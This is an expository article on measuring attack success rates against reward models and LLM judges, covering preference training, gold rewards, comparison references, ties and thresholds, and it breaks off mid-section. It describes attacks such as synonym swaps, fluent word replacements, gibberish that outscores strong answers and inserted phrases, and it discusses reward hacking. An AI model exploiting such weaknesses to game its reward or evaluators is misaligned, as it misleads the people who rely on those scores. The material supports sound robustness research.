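# Counting successful attacks on reward models: comparison rules, thresholds and noise floors

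## Reward models, gold rewards and what an attack success rate counts

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers of language models use it in place of human raters, who are slow and expensive. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several sampled responses and to filter training data.

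Researchers call the reward model a proxy, and its score the proxy reward, because the score only stands in for human judgment. Some bad responses get high scores. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that one leading reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, and another to long texts with gibberish in the middle. An attack on a reward model is a deliberate search for such responses, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that find one. The rate matters because a language model in training may exploit the same weakness by chance, and the training will then reinforce that behavior, which researchers call reward hacking.

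To compute the rate, someone has to decide for each attempt whether the score was high and whether the response was bad. Both judgments need a point of comparison, and choosing one starts with understanding what a reward model's scores mean.

### Training on preference pairs

The training data are comparisons. Each item holds a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that a rater preferred and a response $y_l$ that the rater rejected. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. Under this model, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores:

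$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. A pair with the preferred response two points ahead contributes a loss of 0.13, and a pair with it two points behind contributes 2.13, so most of the correction comes from pairs that the model scores in the wrong order.

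The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A proxy reward of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself. To compare reward models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had to shift each reward model's scores so that the language model's responses averaged zero before any optimisation.

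Preferences are also random under the formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, labelled 300,000 pairs twice, once by always preferring the higher-scoring response and once by drawing each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6% of the pairs.

Developers judge the finished reward model by its preference accuracy, the share of pairs that it orders as the labels do. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on training reward models, says that the benchmark RewardBench measures the fraction of items in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Guessing scores 50% by this rule and 25% on *RewardBench 2* (2025), where the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four.

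Even this simple count depends on how ties are treated, because some reward models give both responses the same score. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that score videos, ranks the models once with ties counted as errors and once with ties left out. Leaving them out moves VisionReward from seventh place to second.

Preference accuracy can be converted into something close to an attack success rate when one response in each pair is an attacked one. *HARVE* (2026) pairs a good response with a hacked version of it and reports how often the reward model scores the good one higher. Average accuracy across eight reward models ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, with ties counted against the model, so the hacked response scored at least as high in 16% to 32% of pairs. One model's accuracy fell to 21.4% on one category of attack, where the hacked response scored at least as high in nearly four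 pairs out of five.

### Where the gold reward comes from

Proxy scores alone cannot reveal a successful attack. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a version of this for training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each response. The complete training record has the same distribution whether every accepted response is correct or some are wrong, so no monitor that reads only the record can tell the two cases apart. An evaluator therefore needs a second measure of quality. The measure that a study treats as true is called the gold reward, and four kinds are in use.

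The cheapest source of gold rewards is another, larger reward model. Gao and colleagues wanted to trace how quality changes as a language model optimises against a proxy, but human labels would have cost too much. They instead treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, labelled 100,000 pairs with it and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. As optimisation went on, the proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward rose and then fell. Aouad and colleagues use the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. This design gives every response an exact gold score, so it allows fine cutoffs on gold loss. But the gold model is also a reward model, so it may be hackable itself. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a reward model as the true reward. They did not train a language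 model directly on it because they found that "it could be hacked with enough optimization pressure".

Human labels come closest to what a reward model estimates, but they are expensive, so studies collect few of them. Bukharin and colleagues had four annotators label 50 pairs for each attack method. The annotators did not know which method had produced which response, and they could rate two responses as similar in quality. With 50 pairs, a success rate of 83% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

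A large language model can also act as the judge. The same study showed each pair to DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 405B in both orders, and recorded a model's preference only when it was the same both times. On one reward model, the same attack succeeded 83% of the time by the human labels, 71% by DeepSeek-R1's and 24% by Llama's. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that attacked responses may fool the judges as well. Requiring agreement can also lower the rate, because a pair whose verdict changes with the order cannot count as a success.

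Some tasks have checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution. In the setting that Moya and colleagues study, the proxy is the automatic checker and the gold reward is actual correctness. They count a response as a hack if the checker accepts it but it is incorrect, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs those tests omit. Gold labels of this kind leave little room for argument, but they exist only for some tasks, and they are binary, so they don't measure how much worse a response became.

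None of the four is a true measure of quality. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) calls true reward "an idealization" and asks that a study state what its independent evaluation measures.

### Four outcomes for an attacked response

If we ignore ties for now, each attacked response falls into one of four categories, depending on whether its proxy reward and its gold reward are each higher or lower than the reference response's.

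| | Gold reward below the reference | Gold reward above the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward above the reference | Worse response, higher score: a successful attack | Better response, higher score: a real improvement |
| Proxy reward below the reference | Worse response, lower score: a failed attack | Better response, lower score: an underrated response |

An attack success rate should count only responses whose proxy reward rose and whose gold reward fell. Counting every response whose proxy reward rose would also include real improvements, because many attacks work by optimising the proxy, and mild optimisation often makes responses better. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model for three times the best number of steps, many of its responses were still good, with quirks such as excessive formatting.

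Counting every disagreement between proxy and gold rewards as a successful attack is also wrong, because it includes good responses that the reward model underrates. These are reward model errors, but they don't help an attacker. Preference accuracy can't separate them from errors that do, because neither response in an ordinary pair is designated as the attacked one. If one response has a higher proxy reward and a lower gold reward than the other, swapping the two reverses both differences, so the error has a direction only when the response under test is fixed.

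Published rules apply this logic in different ways. *RubricArmor* (2026) attacks rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model checks one by one. It counts an attack as successful only if the response earns full reward and a separate judge then confirms a defect that substantially lowers its quality. Moya and colleagues assume a checker that accepts every correct response, so the cell for underrated responses is empty and only the other three remain.

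Cases where the proxy reward rises and the gold reward stays the same are hard to classify because they fall between the columns. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's precision at finding defects, its actual task, did not change. A good argument for counting this as a success is that the score rose for a reason unrelated to quality, and anyone who relied on it would believe in progress that had not happened. The argument against is that nobody received a worse answer. Whether the gold reward appears unchanged also depends on the gold judge, since a coarse one will miss small losses and report more ties. The safest course is to report these cases separately, so that readers can include or exclude them.

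### Two definitions for whole policies

The rules for single responses come from definitions about policies. Here, a policy is a language model treated as a source of responses, and its return $J$ is the average reward of those responses.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exists for which

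$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that cleans a house, where the true reward is one point each for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic then earns a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 and 2. The proxy is hackable because it ranks the first policy higher, while the true reward ranks the second higher. Both inequalities in the definition are strict, so a higher proxy return with an unchanged true return does not make a proxy hackable.

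Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem alongside a corrected version of a companion result, which says that on a finite set of policies, under a mild condition, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. No learned reward model matches human preferences exactly, so nearly all of them are hackable over the set of all policies, but this classification doesn't measure how often an attack works.

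Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a threshold, because optimisation that ends in mediocre responses is not obviously hacking. They take it from a base policy, the one a developer has before optimisation. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward on the base policy's own behaviour, a condition that rules out absurd proxies such as the true reward with its sign flipped. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

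$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

In their language-model experiment, the true return fell from 16.37 under the base policy to 9.16 after unrestrained optimisation of the proxy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets a similar threshold for AI agents in general: an agent's performance is detrimental when it falls below the value attained without deploying the agent.

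The definitions can give different results for the same training run. Suppose the base policy has a true return of 5. Optimisation raises the true return to 10, then lowers it to 7 as the proxy return keeps rising. The proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition because the true return fell from 10 to 7. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no hacking has occurred because 7 is still higher than 5.

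The same split appears when the definitions are applied to responses instead of policies. Skalse's definition becomes a pairwise rule, which looks for two responses that the proxy and gold rewards rank in opposite orders. Laidlaw's suggests a pointwise rule, which checks whether a response's gold reward is below what the reference policy ordinarily produces. The translation is imperfect because returns are averages, so a policy can produce many successful attacks while its average gold reward rises.

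### Ten responses, three rates

Bukharin and colleagues counted the successes of one attack, which swaps words for synonyms, under two rules. On the same test prompts, it succeeded 18.8% of the time when any opposite ordering of two responses counted as a success, and never when the gold reward also had to fall far below its ordinary level. The table uses invented data for ten attacked responses, each to a different prompt. It gives each response's proxy gain (how far its proxy reward lies above the reference) and gold loss (how far its gold reward lies below it), in standard deviations of ordinary responses. The reference is the average ordinary response to the same prompt. All three rules require a positive proxy gain and differ only in how much gold loss they require.

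| Response | Proxy gain | Gold loss | Gold loss zero or more | Gold loss above zero | Gold loss above 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | yes | no | no |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | yes | no | no |
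| 9 | 1.5 | −0.8 | no | no | no |
| 10 | −0.5 | 2.4 | no | no | no |
| Success rate | | | 80% | 60% | 20% |

Responses 7 and 8 are the borderline case, and they account for the whole difference between 80% and 60%. Responses 3 to 6 account for the difference between 60% and 20%. Some of them are barely worse than the reference, and response 4, with a gold loss of 0.1, might count only because of ordinary disagreement between a reward model and its gold labels. If one policy had produced all ten responses, its average gold reward would be 0.88 below the reference, which is hacking by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues whichever column the evaluator published. The rule also determines the denominator. An evaluator who drops response 10 because the attack never raised its proxy reward would report 67% instead of 60%.

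## Choosing what the attacked response is compared with

In the ten-response table, the reference was always the average ordinary response to the same prompt. Published studies use other references: a single ordinary response, the better response in a benchmark pair, the text before the attacker edited it, or an answer from a stronger language model. An attacked response can succeed against one reference and fail against another.

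Write $a$ for the attacked response, $b$ for a second response to the same prompt $x$, $r$ for the proxy reward and $g$ for the gold reward. A pairwise rule counts a success when the two rewards order the responses in opposite ways, with the attacked one ahead on the proxy:

$$r(x,a) > r(x,b) \quad\text{and}\quad g(x,a) < g(x,b).$$

A pointwise rule tests the scores of $a$ against cutoffs:

$$r(x,a) > c_r(x) \quad\text{and}\quad g(x,a) < c_g(x).$$

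The cutoffs can come from the average score of many ordinary responses or from the score of the same text before the edit. Several published rules check only the proxy score against its cutoff and assume that the gold score meets its condition.

### One ordinary response as the partner

Bukharin and colleagues use the pairwise rule for the 18.8% rate in the previous section and for every rate based on human or LLM judgments. For attacks that rewrite an existing text, such as synonym swapping, the attacked response is compared with the response that the language model wrote before the attack. In the tests with a gold reward model, the denominator is 128 prompts with one attacked response each. Their formula includes two responses but doesn't specify which is the attacked one, so an evaluator has to decide this in advance.

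The weakness of this rule is that the partner is a single sample. Another sample from the language model would have a different proxy reward and quality, which could change the verdict on the attacked response. A strong partner usually makes one condition harder to meet and the other easier, because its high proxy reward is hard to beat and its high gold reward is easy to fall short of. A weak partner does the reverse. When Bukharin and colleagues built training pairs from their attacks, they accepted only ordinary responses with an above-average proxy reward, to avoid labeling a poor response as the preferred one. Using the same filter when counting successes would make the proxy condition harder to meet.

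A second weakness appears when the partner is about as good as the attacked response. Swapping words for synonyms barely changes quality, so which response gets the higher gold reward depends on details that judges see differently. Against Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, synonym swapping succeeded 56% of the time according to DeepSeek-R1, about 20% according to human judges and 2% according to Llama 3 405B. The attack that Bukharin and colleagues designed produces much worse responses, and on the same reward model the three kinds of judge put its success rate at 99%, 100% and 99%. A narrow quality gap makes disagreement likely, but a wide one doesn't guarantee agreement, since the judges disagreed about Bukharin and colleagues' attack on the reward model in the previous section. Because similar responses can meet the pairwise rule by chance, Bukharin and colleagues added a stricter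 rule with a cutoff on the gold reward, which the next section covers.

### The better response in a benchmark pair

Preference benchmarks supply pairs that already carry labels. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, edit the rejected response $y_l$ into a new version $y_l'$ and count a success when it scores higher than the chosen response $y_w$:

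$$r(x,y_l') > r(x,y_w).$$

The evaluation used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen and three rejected responses, and included only prompts whose responses the reward models ranked correctly before the attack. Success rates are therefore out of 300 edited responses. On a reward model without adversarial training, random edits to characters and words succeeded 93.3% of the time, token swaps guided by the model's gradients 95.3%, and word replacements suggested by a language model 99.3%.

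Comparing an attacked rejected response with the chosen one has a clear advantage over comparing it with an ordinary response. The pair is already labelled and the reward model ranked it correctly before the attack, so a success means that the attack turned a correct ranking into a wrong one. The disadvantage is that nobody measures the gold reward after the edit. The rule assumes that a rejected response stays worse than the chosen one however much the attacker changes it. This is a safe assumption for random edits, because they produce mostly garbled text.

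The assumption that the preference label still holds after the attack is weaker for fluent edits. In one example from Tamber and colleagues, the prompt asks for instructions for building a generator of racial slurs, the chosen response refuses, and the rejected one complies. After 195 word replacements, the rejected response outscored the refusal, but its last lines included garbled warnings that sharing such content is dangerous and generating it is illegal. The earlier steps still comply with the request, so the label probably holds, but part of the score increase may come from the edits making the response more like a refusal.

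Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, add a check for this problem. They ask Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 whether each altered response still belongs to its class, for example whether a harmful response is still harmful, and they define their success rate over the responses that do. Their rule also runs in both directions:

$$r(x,y_w') < r(x,y_l) \quad\text{or}\quad r(x,y_w) < r(x,y_l').$$

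Tamber and colleagues use the second condition. The first counts a good response that the attack pushed below a bad one. That is a real error and useful for retraining a reward model, which is why Pathmanathan and Huang wanted it, but it belongs with the underrated responses of the previous section. An attack success rate should leave it out or list it separately.

### The attacked text before the edit

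The same paper by Tamber and colleagues applies a pointwise rule to a different attack. Here the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence $s$ into the chosen response, and any increase in score counts as a success:

$$r(x,y_w + s) > r(x,y_w).$$

A sentence insertion counts as successful if it raises the text's score above its earlier value. This is much easier than overtaking another response, yet the success rate was only 2.33%, because the sentences are drawn at random and each is tried once, whereas the editing attacks search through up to 512 rounds of 256 candidates each and stop when they succeed. The two rates appear in the same table row, but they don't show that sentence insertion is forty times less dangerous than word replacement, because they differ in the success condition, the starting text and the effort behind each attempt.

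A rule that counts any score rise as a success can also count attacks that change no decision, such as an insertion that raises the score of a chosen response that already ranked first. Small rises may not even be errors. Tamber and colleagues remark that a word replacement can suit its context, in which case a slightly higher score is not a concern.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of success for the same attacks on language models that act as judges, where the judge's score is the proxy reward. The attacks started from deliberately poor answers, which the researchers checked by hand. The strongest of the 15 attacks succeeded 94.55% of the time under a pointwise rule, which required only that the answer's score rise, and 51.06% of the time under a pairwise rule, which required the judge to pick the attacked answer over a good reference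 answer.

Their pointwise rule tries to exclude score increases that come from improvements in the text. It divides the judge's ten-point score by ten, takes the change in that score and subtracts the change in a separate quality measure, such as similarity to a reference translation. It counts any positive result as a success. This is better than ignoring quality, but it can count an attack as successful even when the judge's score fell. For example, if an attack lowers the judge's score from 7 to 6 and the quality measure from 0.8 to 0.5, the result is $-0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2$, which counts as a success. An evaluator who uses such a difference should also require that the proxy reward, here the judge's score, rose.

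### A strong answer as the reference

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, compare each attacked response with one answer that GPT-5 gave to the same prompt:

$$r(x,a) > r(x,y_{\text{GPT-5}}).$$

The attack targeted an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. It used 100 prompts with eight attacked responses each, so success rates are out of 800 responses. Two versions of the attack succeeded on 97.6% and 100% of the responses. Their average proxy rewards were +33.64 and +43.78, compared with +17.48 for the GPT-5 answers.

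The study applies no gold test, because the attacked responses are repeated fragments in several languages that answer nothing. This is reasonable for text this bad, since a judge would add cost and little information. The rule does not suit milder attacks, because a fluent response that outscores GPT-5's answer could be a better answer. It also does not show whether any gibberish would outscore GPT-5's answer, which Zhang and colleagues checked separately with random text.

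A GPT-5 answer is hard to beat on proxy score, and how hard depends on the prompt. Two of the GPT-5 answers that Zhang and colleagues print scored +28.75 and +30.63, far above the average of +17.48. An attacked response that scored +25 would easily beat an average GPT-5 answer but lose to both of these. Average scores are still useful, because success rates near 100% hide differences in the size of the lead. On average, the two versions led the GPT-5 answers by 16 and 26 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, even the smaller lead means that the reward model prefers the gibberish with a probability above 99.9999%.

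### Reward models that only compare

All the rules so far that use a cutoff need a number for each response, and some reward models do not produce one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, separate pointwise reward models, which give each response its own score, from pairwise ones, which take two responses and return the preferred one:

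$$R_{\text{point}}(x,y) = r, \qquad R_{\text{pair}}(x,y_1,y_2) = y^*.$$

A pairwise reward model doesn't score individual responses, so an evaluator can't use it to test whether a response scores above the average of ordinary responses, or by how many standard deviations. The pairwise rules still apply, because the evaluator can show the model an edited text next to the original, or an attacked response next to a partner. Both kinds of test work on a reward model that gives scores.

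*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) scores each candidate by its average probability of winning against the others. This score depends on which other candidates are in the set, and adding weak ones raises it for every stronger candidate. It therefore amounts to a pairwise count with many partners.

In the first study of such attacks on LLM judges, Raina and colleagues tested whether judges are harder to fool when they compare texts than when they score them. They appended a fixed phrase of up to four words to a text. When the judge scored overall summary quality from 1 to 5, the phrase raised the average score from 3.73 to 4.74. When the judge compared summaries, it raised the average probability of winning from 50% to 51.34%. Scores and probabilities have no common unit, so the study measured success by the attacked summary's rank among the 16 candidates for its passage,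 with the other 15 left unattacked. An attack without effect leaves the average rank at 8.5, and a perfect one brings it to 1. Four words moved nearly every text to rank 1 under scoring but improved the rank only a little under comparison.

Their explanation was that a phrase has to work against every possible partner when the judge compares, while a scored text has no competitor. The later results of Li and colleagues only partly fit that pattern. Comparison was still harder to fool than scoring, and adding candidates helped, with the largest drop in attack success between two and three candidates. But attacks still succeeded about half the time against a good reference answer, so the judges were far from robust, and the 2024 result should not serve as evidence that comparison protects today's judges.

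### Ties and presentation order

A judge shown two responses together may favour one because of its position. This bias affects LLM judges that supply gold labels and reward models that compare responses in pairs. Studies handle it in three ways. Bukharin and colleagues require the same verdict in both orders. Li and colleagues count the two orders as separate trials, so their denominator is twice the number of cases. Raina and colleagues average the probabilities from the two orders.

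If the gold judge always picks the response shown first, regardless of content, the first method never records a preference and gives a success rate of 0%. The third gives a probability of 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference. The second gives a success rate of 50%, because the attacked response wins whenever it is shown first. A pairwise rate of 51.06% under the second method is therefore hard to interpret without the same judge's rate on unattacked responses.

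Requiring the same verdict in both presentation orders removes a fixed position bias but only reduces the effect of randomness. If a gold judge picks at random between two equally good responses, the attacked response loses a single comparison half the time and loses both of two independent comparisons a quarter of the time. Such verdicts are common. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each scored responses and also chose between them. The average gaps between paired responses were 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, and neither judge's scores differed significantly between the two sets. Both judges still picked winners, and on many questions with almost no score gap, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

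Gold labels taken from scores allow ties, but they contain far too many. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs, even on a scale from 0 to 100. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although a more reliable label favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared those responses directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Direct comparison usually finds a real difference in quality, but it often reports one when there is none. An evaluator doesn't know in advance whether two responses differ in quality, so the judge should compare them directly, in both orders, and be allowed to declare a tie.

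The pairwise rule requires a strictly lower gold reward, so a pair that human annotators mark as similar in quality cannot be a success, but it can still affect the success rate. Suppose the reward model scores the attacked response higher in all 50 pairs, and annotators find that response worse in 20, similar in 10 and better in 20. The success rate is 40% if the similar pairs stay in the denominator and 50% if they don't. They should stay, because each one is an attack in which annotators found no loss of quality. Dropping them inflates the success rate of attacks that sometimes leave quality unchanged.

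### What counts as one attempt

Even with a fixed reference answer, the success rate can be counted per response or per prompt. Zhang and colleagues report both for an attack on a second reward model: 743 of 800 responses (92.9%) beat their GPT-5 answer, and at least one of the eight responses did so on 94 of 100 prompts. The two rates are close because the failures were concentrated in a few prompts. All eight responses failed on six prompts, which account for 48 of the 57 failures. If each response had an independent 7% chance of failing, all eight would fail on the same prompt only about once in a billion prompts.

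The reference is the likely cause. The attacked responses averaged +14.81 and varied little within a prompt, while one GPT-5 answer printed in the paper scored +18.50. All eight attacked responses to a prompt would typically score below an answer like that. The 800 responses therefore behave more like 100 independent trials, and a standard error that treats them as 800 would be too small.

An attempt can also include a selection step. Bukharin and colleagues generate four attacked responses per prompt and keep the one on which two reward models disagree most. When they left out this filtering, one success rate fell from 92.9% to 73.3%. The filtered rate measures what an attacker with a good selection method achieves, and the unfiltered rate measures the raw output. Search effort also affects the success rate. Tamber and colleagues attacked a search model they had trained to resist random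 edits, and succeeded 9% of the time with a short search and 78% with a longer one. A low rate can therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attacker stopped early.

Readers can sometimes work out a denominator from the percentages. Bukharin and colleagues describe 50 human-labelled pairs per method, so every rate should be a multiple of 2%. But their table includes 19.61%, which matches 10 of 51, and 78.85%, which matches 41 of 52. These differences in the number of pairs are too small to affect any conclusion, though they could matter in a study with fewer pairs.

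### One response against five references

The scores in the table are invented, and both rewards are on a scale from 0 to 10. The attacked response, an edited version of a benchmark's rejected response, has a proxy reward of 6.0 and a gold reward of 4.0.

| Reference | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Condition for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response 1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | Higher proxy, lower gold | Success |
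| Ordinary response 2 | 6.4 | 5.0 | Higher proxy, lower gold | Failure |
| Text before the edit | 4.5 | 4.2 | Any rise in proxy | Success |
| Text before the edit | 4.5 | 4.2 | Proxy change exceeds gold change | Success |
| Benchmark's chosen response | 7.1 | 8.0 | Higher proxy | Failure |
| GPT-5's answer | 8.0 | 9.0 | Higher proxy | Failure |

Under the rank measure of Raina and colleagues, the response moves from third to second place when ranked with the two ordinary responses, which is a partial success.

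Suppose instead that the edit had improved the response, giving it a gold reward of 7.0. The first row becomes a failure because the response is better than its partner. The fourth row also becomes a failure because the gold reward rose by 2.8 and the proxy reward by only 1.5. The third row remains a success because its condition does not depend on the gold reward.

The right reference depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Comparing the attacked response with the text before the edit shows whether an attack can move the score at all, which is useful for finding weak spots. Comparing it with the benchmark's chosen response shows whether an attack can overturn a known ranking. Comparing it with GPT-5's answer suits settings where a bad response would have to beat a strong one, such as a public leaderboard.

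Training a language model involves none of those comparisons. Tamber and colleagues, for example, sample four responses per prompt from the model in training and subtract the group's average proxy reward from each score, so each response is judged only against the model's other responses. If the attacked response and the two ordinary ones formed such a group, the average would be 5.87, and the attacked response would lie 0.13 above it. Training would reinforce it slightly, although it scores lower than ordinary response 2, the benchmark's chosen response and GPT-5's answer. An evaluator concerned about reward hacking in training should therefore compare each attacked response with several ordinary responses from the same language model. A comparison with only one depends too much on chance, and training never compares the model's responses with a stronger model's answer.

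## Setting thresholds for proxy gain and gold loss

An evaluator who uses several ordinary responses as the reference must also decide how large the proxy gain and gold loss must be for an attack to succeed. A sign-only rule accepts any gain and any loss, so response 4 in the ten-response table counted as a success with a gold loss of 0.1. An absolute threshold is a fixed number on the reward model's own scale, such as a score above 10 or a lead of 2 points. A relative threshold depends on the ordinary responses to the same prompt, for example two standard deviations below their mean. Which of these rules are meaningful depends on how much the reward model's training determines about its scores.

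### Which cutoffs survive a change in the scores

Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences, a reward model $r$ and a copy shifted by a different constant for each prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, predict the same preferences. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that they also rank the responses to each prompt identically. A raw cutoff can still treat them differently. If the cutoff is 10, an attacked response that scores 8 under $r$ fails, but with $c(x) = 3$ it scores 11 under $r'$ and succeeds. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the Bradley-Terry model covers only items that can be compared directly, so in effect each prompt has its own model, and the reward model merges them all into one network. The training loss does not align these models' zero points. The same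 is true of a gold reward model trained on pairs.

Other changes to the scores affect the verdict under some rules but not others. The table shows whether each rule's verdict on an attacked response stays the same after shifting each prompt's scores, shifting and stretching them, or passing them through any increasing function.

| Condition on the attacked response | Shift | Shift and stretch | Any increasing function |
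|---|---|---|---|
| Score above a fixed level | can change | can change | can change |
| Lead of a fixed number of points | same | can change | can change |
| Lead of a fixed number of standard deviations | same | same | can change |
| Higher than a fixed share of ordinary responses | same | same | same |
| Higher than one reference response | same | same | same |

The last row is the sign-only rule, and the best reason to use it is its robustness. *HARVE* could apply it to eight reward models from five families without rescaling anything. However, it treats a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 20.

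Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much the share of responses kept by a fixed cutoff changes on other data. They chose a raw score cutoff that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses. In the other half, the same cutoff kept 26% to 35%. On the successor dataset, HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models. Some of that increase could reflect a real difference in quality, because the two datasets draw their responses from different sources. But on HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the reward models' scores and almost none of the variation in human ratings.

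The same study also found that removing the prompt-specific part of the scores made them worse for selecting good responses across prompts. It pooled the responses to many prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores and averaged their human ratings. Subtracting from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt preserved every within-prompt ranking, but it lowered the average rating of the kept responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So the prompt-specific part contains information about quality, even though pairwise training doesn't constrain it.

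When a developer filters a dataset with one cutoff for all prompts, an attack succeeds if the response gets past the cutoff, so the filter's raw cutoff is the right threshold for counting successes. When responses compete only with others to the same prompt, as in best-of-n sampling, the evaluator should measure the gain within the prompt.

### Reading a score gap as a preference

A gap between two scores survives the shift, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a predicted preference, which is 88% for a lead of 2 points. An evaluator can also start from a required probability $p$ and solve for the lead $\Delta$:

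$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A predicted preference of 90% requires a lead of 2.2 points, and 99% requires 4.6 points. These thresholds work for any reward model that is calibrated, meaning that raters choose the higher-scoring response in 90% of the pairs where the model predicts a 90% preference.

Hong and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the preferred response's score lead grows, so training keeps widening the leads and the model becomes over-confident. They found that the distance between the model's internal representations of preferred and rejected responses grew throughout training. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that calibration error fell as the share of wrong labels in the training data rose, probably because large leads incur a high loss when labels contradict each other.

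An evaluator can check calibration by sorting pairs into bins of similar predicted probability and comparing each bin's average prediction with how often the predictions came true. The average difference over the bins is the expected calibration error. The check fails if the evaluator always uses the probability predicted for the rater's preferred response, because that outcome always comes true and even a perfectly calibrated model would look too cautious. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by including each pair a second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed.

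The score gaps of a poorly calibrated reward model can still be usable after a correction. *WildReward* (2026) fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, so that $\sigma(a\Delta + b)$ matches the observed preferences, and reports a remaining calibration error below 3%. If the fit gave $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, a lead of 2 points would mean a 73% chance of being preferred instead of 88%, and a 90% chance would require a lead of 4.4 points.

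Calibration on ordinary pairs, however, is weak evidence of calibration on attacked ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared a reward model's accuracy with the Bradley-Terry curve at each size of lead. It concluded that the scores predict preferences during training if they stay within the range that the check covered. Attacks tend to leave that range, as the gibberish of Zhang and colleagues suggests, with its average lead of 26 points. Such a lead measures the size of the reward model's error, and a threshold in predicted preference is useful only for the proxy side of the rule.

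### Scores between 0 and 1

Some reward models support an absolute cutoff. Process reward models score each step of a piece of reasoning, often between 0 and 1. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on mathematics. At each step, the two Skywork models estimate the probability of eventually solving the problem, and the study used the last step's score. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and the study used the lowest score of any step. Because the ends of the scale have fixed meanings, 0.9 is a high score on every problem. The paper sets no formal cutoff for success, but it describes its strongest attacks as pushing the rewards of flawed reasoning above 0.9, and an evaluator could adopt that figure.

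One of their attacks searched for 100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, to add to flawed solutions. The search used eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the test used eight solutions to problems from the 2025 edition. Each score is an average over eight solutions.

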